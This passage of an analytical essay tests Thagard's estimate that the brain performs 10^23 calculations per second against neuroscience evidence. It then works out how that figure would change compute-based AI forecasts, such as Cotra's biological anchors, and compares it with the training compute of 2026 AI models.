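The best evidence that a neuron can store more than synaptic weights comes from Purkinje cells, large neurons in the cerebellum, which helps control movement. Johansson, Jirenhed and colleagues (2014), in *Memory trace and timing mechanism localized to cerebellar Purkinje cells*, trained these cells in ferrets. They stimulated the fibres that carry a cell's ordinary input and then, after a fixed delay, the fibre that carries its teaching signal. After training, the cell responded to the ordinary input with a pause in firing, timed to match the delay.

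The standard explanation was that other cells supply the timing. The researchers had bypassed most of those cells by stimulating the Purkinje cell's immediate inputs, and the timed pause persisted when a drug blocked inhibition from neighbouring cells. They concluded that the Purkinje cell itself can learn an interval of hundreds of milliseconds. In 2015 the group reported that drugs that block the receptor protein mGluR7 abolished the learned pause.

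This is a stronger case than any of Thagard's examples, because something inside the cell appears to store what the animal has learned. But the stored information is quite simple. A model could represent the delay with a few extra numbers for each cell, or at worst for each synapse, without needing a processor for every protein.

Thagard lacked an example of a task on which adding chemistry improves a model, but later work comes close to providing one. Artificial networks tend to overwrite old memories when they learn new things. Marcus Benna and Stefano Fusi proposed in 2016 that real synapses avoid this because each contains several processes that run at different speeds. Kaplanis and colleagues then built synapses of this kind into artificial learning systems, which forgot less as a result. Carlsmith notes that they added 30 variables to each synapse, but running time rose by a factor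 of only 1.5 to 2.

The chemistry in a neuron's branches might take more computation to model. Beniaguev and colleagues (2020) trained artificial networks to predict the output of a detailed model of a cortical neuron, millisecond by millisecond. When they left out the effects of NMDA receptors, which detect coincidences, a network with one hidden layer was enough. With the receptors included, the network needed seven layers, so one type of protein can evidently make a neuron much harder to predict. Carlsmith calculates that running the seven-layer network takes about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s per neuron, or 2 × 10^21 for the whole brain.

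Even so, the result is 50 times lower than Thagard's figure, and the researchers thought that a smaller network would probably work. Carlsmith also estimates, very roughly, that running the original detailed model for every neuron would take 10^24 FLOP/s, so the trained network reproduces the model's output with about a thousandth of the computation. A neuron also doesn't have the abilities of the network that predicts it, just as a hurricane doesn't have the abilities of a supercomputer that predicts its path.

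Among the experts whom Carlsmith consulted, Stephen Larson, who works on simulating the worm *C. elegans*, assumed biological complexity by default and preferred to plan for the worst case. He also warned that the record of simple models may be misleading, since the systems modelled successfully so far may be the easy ones. De Schutter argued that evolution works by adding complexity. Eric Jonas had heard no convincing argument for a limit on how much a neuron can store, and thought that computation in dendrites could conceivably add one to five orders of magnitude to the computing power a simple model needs. These are good reasons to distrust a confident estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s, but they don't support 10^23. A simple model needs at most about 10^15 FLOP/s, so five more orders of magnitude would bring the total to 10^20.

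A more recent simulation made accurate predictions with almost no chemistry. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) modelled a fruit fly's brain with more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synaptic connections. Each model neuron adds up its inputs and fires when the total reaches a threshold. The model included the wiring and the type of transmitter each neuron releases, but not neuropeptides. It correctly predicted which neurons respond to tastes such as sugar and which ones the fly needs to start feeding. But a hungry fly reacts to sugar differently from one that has just eaten, and hunger works largely through hormones and neuropeptides. Chemistry therefore helps determine when the fly uses the feeding reflex, even though the wiring seems to be enough to explain the reflex itself.

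### Thagard's later work

Thagard later argued against looking for thought at too small a scale. In a paper with Litt and colleagues, he rejected the theory that the brain is a quantum computer. They compared the brain to a bird's wing, which depends on the bonds between the atoms in its feathers, but whose shape, stiffness and strength explain how the bird flies. They also argued that quantum states wouldn't last long enough to be useful. By one estimate, these states would survive for about 10^-20 seconds in a neuron and 10^-13 seconds in a microtubule, whereas even the fastest neurons work in milliseconds.

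The timing argument doesn't apply to proteins, many of which work at the speed of spikes or more slowly, so Thagard could consistently reject quantum computing in the brain and accept molecular computing. Other parts of the paper are harder to reconcile with his estimate of 10^23 calculations per second. Litt and colleagues object that plants have microtubules too, and ask whether carrots and rutabagas also perform quantum computation. A similar objection applies to counting proteins, because livers contain proteins too. Litt and colleagues also question whether the brain needs the power of a quantum computer, since no known mental ability seems to require it. Thagard's article doesn't identify an ability that requires 10^23 calculations per second either.

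In his 2022 article *Energy Requirements Undermine Substrate Independence and Mind-Body Functionalism*, Thagard gives a different argument for the importance of the brain's material. He argues that processing information takes energy and that the amount depends on what the system is made of, so thinking isn't independent of its physical basis. He doesn't present this as a strict proof. The brain needs only 20 watts, and he cites an estimate that an artificial neural network of the same size would need half a gigawatt on ordinary computers.

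The article doesn't mention 10^23. Thagard explains how the brain outperforms computers by referring to its 86 billion neurons working in parallel, and he doesn't mention proteins as processors. By then he was basing his accounts of emotion and consciousness on a theory developed by Chris Eliasmith, whose simulations use simple spiking neurons. Thagard still accepted that the mind might depend on molecular mechanisms as well as neural and social ones. But the brain's low power consumption, which he now emphasised, counts against his earlier estimate, because a brain that uses less energy can carry out fewer irreversible molecular steps.

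## What the figure does to forecasts based on the brain

Thagard presented his estimate as a reason to doubt Kurzweil's forecast that a personal computer would match the brain's computing power by around 2020. If the brain performs 10^23 calculations per second rather than 10^15, computers have to become another 100 million times faster, which takes about 27 doublings. At 12 to 18 months per doubling, that adds 27 to 40 years. If the rest of Kurzweil's forecast was right, the date would move from 2020 to between 2047 and 2060.

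Thagard misstated Kurzweil's number as 10^15. Kurzweil used 2 × 10^16, and reaching 10^23 from there takes about 22 doublings, which puts the date between 2042 and 2053. If Thagard's product is corrected to 10^26, the date would fall between 2052 and 2068.

These delays are short for such a large disagreement because exponential growth multiplies computing speed by 100 million in a few decades. They also depend heavily on the pace of growth. If computing speed doubled only every three years, the 27 doublings would last until about 2100.

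### When a machine could run a brain

Sandberg and Bostrom applied similar reasoning to whole brain emulation. For each level of emulation, they estimated the first year in which a million dollars would buy a fast enough computer. They did this for two trends, estimating that the computing power a dollar buys grows tenfold every 3.7 years for supercomputers and every 6.4 years for commodity computers.

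| Speed required (FLOP/s) | Supercomputer trend | Commodity trend |
|---|---|---|
| 10^18 (level 4) | 2019 | 2042 |
| 10^22 (level 5) | 2033 | 2068 |
| 10^23 (Thagard, interpolated) | 2037 | 2074 |
| 10^25 (level 6) | 2044 | 2087 |
| 10^27 (level 8) | 2052 | 2100 |

With a billion dollars, a project could reach each speed about 11 years earlier on the supercomputer trend and 19 years earlier on the commodity trend. It could then reach 10^23 FLOP/s in 2026 on the supercomputer trend or 2055 on the commodity trend. The choice of trend matters more here than a thousandfold change in the requirement. Without the billion dollars, the two dates for 10^23 FLOP/s are 37 years apart, while raising the requirement from 10^22 to 10^25 FLOP/s delays the date by 11 or 19 years, depending on the trend.

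Prices from 2020 allow a rough check of both trends. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, a summary of his longer report, Carlsmith (2020) notes that the Fugaku supercomputer cost about $1 billion and performed 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s. According to the supercomputer trend, $1 billion should have bought more than twice that speed in 2008. The commodity trend was about right for Fugaku but too slow for graphics processors. At $10,000 each, a hundred V100 graphics processors would have cost $1 million and performed up to 10^16 FLOP/s in total. The commodity trend doesn't reach that speed until 2029, while the supercomputer trend reaches it in 2012, so the supercomputer trend's dates look too early on both comparisons.

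All of these dates are for running a brain-like system that already exists. AI developers first have to create one by training, which means running a system a great many times. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, for example, trained on about 5 million games of Go.

### From brain speed to training compute

The best-known attempt to include training is *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra 2020), a draft report for Open Philanthropy that drew on Carlsmith's research. TAI, or transformative AI, is AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra asked how much computation it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020, and when somebody would be able to afford that much.

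She starts with a central estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain's speed. She then assumes that a transformative model would need about ten times as much computation, because human designs tend to be less efficient than natural ones. This gives 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, which is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. For a model that reads, that amount of data is three or four words.

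The speed of the model determines its number of parameters, the values adjusted during training. In the neural networks of 2020, each parameter took part in a fairly predictable number of operations. Cotra divides the 10^16 by about 30 to get 3 × 10^14 parameters, which is close to the number of synapses in the brain.

Larger models need more training data, and how long each piece of data takes to produce depends on what the model has to learn. Cotra calls this the effective horizon length: the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. It may be about a second for predicting the next word, but months or years for learning new skills as efficiently as people do. Her formula is:

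training FLOP = *F* × *H* × 1,700 × *P*^0.8

Here *F* is the FLOP per subjective second, *H* is the horizon length in subjective seconds and *P* is the number of parameters. With a horizon of 8.8 hours, or about 32,000 seconds, the central values give 10^16 × 32,000 × 6.5 × 10^14, or 2 × 10^35 FLOP. Cotra used probability distributions instead of single values and got a median of 3 × 10^34.

To turn training compute into a date, Cotra projected what developers could afford. According to a 2022 explainer by Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, she assumed that better algorithms would halve the necessary computation every two to three years and that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years until it had fallen a millionfold. Spending on a single training run could rise to 1 percent of the largest country's GDP. Her model put the chance of transformative AI arriving at 8 percent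 before 2030, 47 percent before 2050 and 78 percent before 2100, with a median of 2052.

### The anchors with Thagard's figure

Cotra was unsure which biological quantity was the right guide, so she combined six, which she called anchors. Three are versions of the neural network calculation above with short, medium and long horizons (medians of about 32 seconds, 8.8 hours and one year). The genome anchor uses the same formula with a long horizon, but sets the number of parameters to 750 million, the number of bytes of information in the human genome. The lifetime anchor is the computation a brain performs while growing up, and the evolution anchor is all the computation in animal brains since the first neurons.

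The lifetime anchor is the simplest to work out. Cotra takes a billion seconds, or 32 years, as the time a person needs to reach full productivity:

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

10^23 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^32 FLOP

She didn't expect AI training to be as efficient as a child's learning, partly because AI systems need far more data than people do. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, was trained on about a hundred human lifetimes' worth of reading. She therefore set the median for this anchor a thousand times higher, at 10^27. Using Thagard's figure raises it to 10^35.

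The genome anchor also rises by eight orders of magnitude, because the model has to run faster but the genome stays the same size. Under the neural network anchors, training compute rises by more than 14 orders of magnitude, because a model that performs 10^8 times as many operations per second also has 10^8 times as many parameters, and by Cotra's formula it needs 10^6.4 times as much data.

Thagard's figure would also raise the evolution anchor, which is based on nematodes, a kind of tiny worm, rather than the human brain. Cotra treated the nematode as the average ancestor, gave each worm 10^4 FLOP/s, and assumed that 10^21 of them were alive at any time for 10^16 seconds. If proteins are counted in human neurons, they should be counted in worm neurons too. Thagard's figure comes to 10^12 calculations per second for each human neuron. At that rate, a worm with 302 neurons would perform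 3 × 10^14 per second, and the evolutionary total would rise from 10^41 to 3 × 10^51.

| Anchor | Weight | Cotra's median (FLOP) | With 10^23 FLOP/s for the brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 10^27 | 10^35 |
| Neural network, short horizon | 20% | 10^31 | 3 × 10^45 |
| Genome | 10% | 3 × 10^33 | 3 × 10^41 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 30% | 3 × 10^34 | 8 × 10^48 |
| Neural network, long horizon | 15% | 10^38 | 3 × 10^52 |
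| Evolution | 10% | 10^41 | 3 × 10^51 |
| None of these is enough | 10% | – | – |

Most of the amounts of computation in the last column would be unaffordable. Cotra estimated that a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP in 2020. If the price fell by a factor of a million, a trillion dollars would buy 10^35 FLOP. If algorithms also doubled in efficiency every two years until 2100, which is faster than Cotra expected, they would add a factor of 10^12, making the total equivalent to 10^47 FLOP. The medium-horizon, long-horizon and evolution anchors would still require more than that at their medians. Together with the possibility that no anchor is enough, they account for 65 percent of the weight.

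But someone who believed Thagard's figure shouldn't keep those weights. One of Cotra's main reasons for giving the lifetime anchor only 5 percent was that it made transformative AI look too cheap. If 10^27 FLOP were enough, companies could nearly have afforded it already, and she thought they would have been spending far more. She therefore ruled out the lowest amounts of computation, which raised the anchor's median to about 10^28. That objection doesn't apply at 10^35 FLOP, so a believer in molecular computation could reasonably move weight to the lifetime anchor. The resulting forecast would put transformative AI late, but not out of reach.

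### A small probability of a very large number

The last column shows the effect of replacing Cotra's central estimate with 10^23 FLOP/s. She had no reason to make that substitution. The part of her report that sets out the anchors and their weights doesn't mention Thagard and relies on Carlsmith, who didn't use Thagard's figure.

Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s was more likely than not enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software. He gave a probability of less than 10 percent that more than 10^21 is required. Thagard's figure is a hundred times higher than that, so the probability that the brain's abilities require that much should be lower, and the brain's energy supply is one reason to make it much lower. It is hard to reduce the probability to zero, however, because, as Carlsmith points out, it is generally easier to show that some amount of computation is enough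 than to show that it is strictly necessary. He is not a neuroscientist and described the science as very far from settled.

Cotra's model can account for this kind of doubt because it uses a range of values for the brain's speed, and a high estimate that is probably wrong shifts its forecast only slightly later. Suppose someone accepts her forecast but adds a 5 percent chance that the brain's true requirement is 10^23 and that transformative AI is therefore impossible this century. The probability of transformative AI before 2050 falls from 47 to about 45 percent, and before 2100 from 78 to 74 percent. The median moves by perhaps two years.

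### The comparison with current AI

By 2026 there was better evidence about what a given amount of training can achieve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. backslashN (2026) wrote in a forum thread, *backslashN's Shortform*, that this total includes the reinforcement learning that follows a model's initial training. Another commenter in the thread noted that the largest models may have used more.

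A brain performing 10^23 calculations per second would complete 10^26 operations in about 17 minutes. At 10^15 calculations per second, it would need some 3,000 years, or about a hundred of Cotra's 32-year lifetimes.

These models write software, prove theorems and hold conversations in dozens of languages. If Thagard's figure is right, developers produced these abilities with less computation than a person's brain performs during a coffee break. The abilities therefore don't require anywhere near a lifetime of computing at 10^23 operations per second, which would be 10^32 operations, a million times more. This is strong evidence against using Thagard's figure as a threshold when forecasting when AI will be able to do a given kind of work.

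A machine's performance on a task does not show how much computing the brain does. A pocket calculator multiplies faster than any person, but nobody infers from this that brains perform fewer operations than calculators. Claude models learn from text in which people have already written down the results of their thinking, and they don't have to control a body or keep it alive, so they may match people at some tasks with less computing than a brain uses.

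A defender of the molecular view could also argue that the extra computation in the brain's chemistry lets people learn from so little data. A child learns to talk after hearing a tiny fraction of the words that a language model reads. The comparison with Claude can't rule out this explanation. But evolution may have built useful assumptions about faces, language and physical objects into the brain before birth, as Cotra suggests, and that would explain some of this advantage without a million times more computation.

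The figure also gives odd results for simpler animals. If each neuron in a nematode performed as many calculations as a human one, the worm would perform 3 × 10^14 per second, three times as many as a V100. Researchers have trained neural networks on single chips of that kind to do many things no worm can do. Either a computer would not have to reproduce what most of the worm's molecular events do, or those events serve some purpose that nobody has discovered.

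### Whether brain compute predicts anything about AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, thought it was a mistake to base AI forecasts on the brain's computing power, whatever figure was used. His *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) presents the criticism as an imaginary conversation that begins in 1988 with Moravec, who had projected strong AI for about 2010. He argued that AI developers don't build brains, so we can infer little from the number of operations in a brain about how many their methods will need, and nothing about when a better method will appear. He expected a paradigm change to make the calculation irrelevant, and he separately thought that Cotra's dates were too late.

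If matching the brain's speed doesn't bring AI, then being far from that speed doesn't rule it out. This weakens Thagard's use of the number as much as Kurzweil's. Thagard partly accepted the point when he allowed that engineers might build highly intelligent specialised machines by other means.

Cotra's framework already partly allowed for Yudkowsky's objection. She estimated when one rather brute-force route to transformative AI would become affordable, and expected researchers to find other routes if that took many decades. She therefore thought her model gave too low a probability of transformative AI by later dates. In 2022 she moved her own median earlier, to 2040.

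A 2026 retrospective, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, found that the biological part of the model had contributed little to its error. Cotra had been roughly right about spending and the price of computation. Her big error was estimating algorithmic progress at about 30 percent a year, when the measured rate was closer to 200 percent. She had said that she spent less time on this input than on any other. With measured growth rates, a later version of the model by Tom Davidson gives a date of about 2030. Removing every anchor except the medium-horizon one barely changes the result.

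Yudkowsky was right that the dates were too late, but the retrospective gives less support to his reasons, because no new paradigm had replaced the scaling of neural networks by 2026.

Growth rates also determine how much later AI would arrive if Thagard's figure were right. Cotra's assumptions imply that effective computation, which combines hardware, spending and better algorithms, grows about 3.6-fold a year. At that pace, it would take 26 years to cover the 14 extra orders of magnitude that Thagard's figure adds to a neural network anchor, compared with 14 years at the measured pace of 10.7-fold a year. Neither pace could continue that long without enormous budgets, so the real delay would be longer. Even so, an error in the growth rate can offset much of a very large error about the brain.

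Leading forecasts now rely mostly on measured trends in what AI can do and on evidence of how much AI is speeding up its own development. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* covers trends in capability scores and task lengths, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers AI's effect on its own development.
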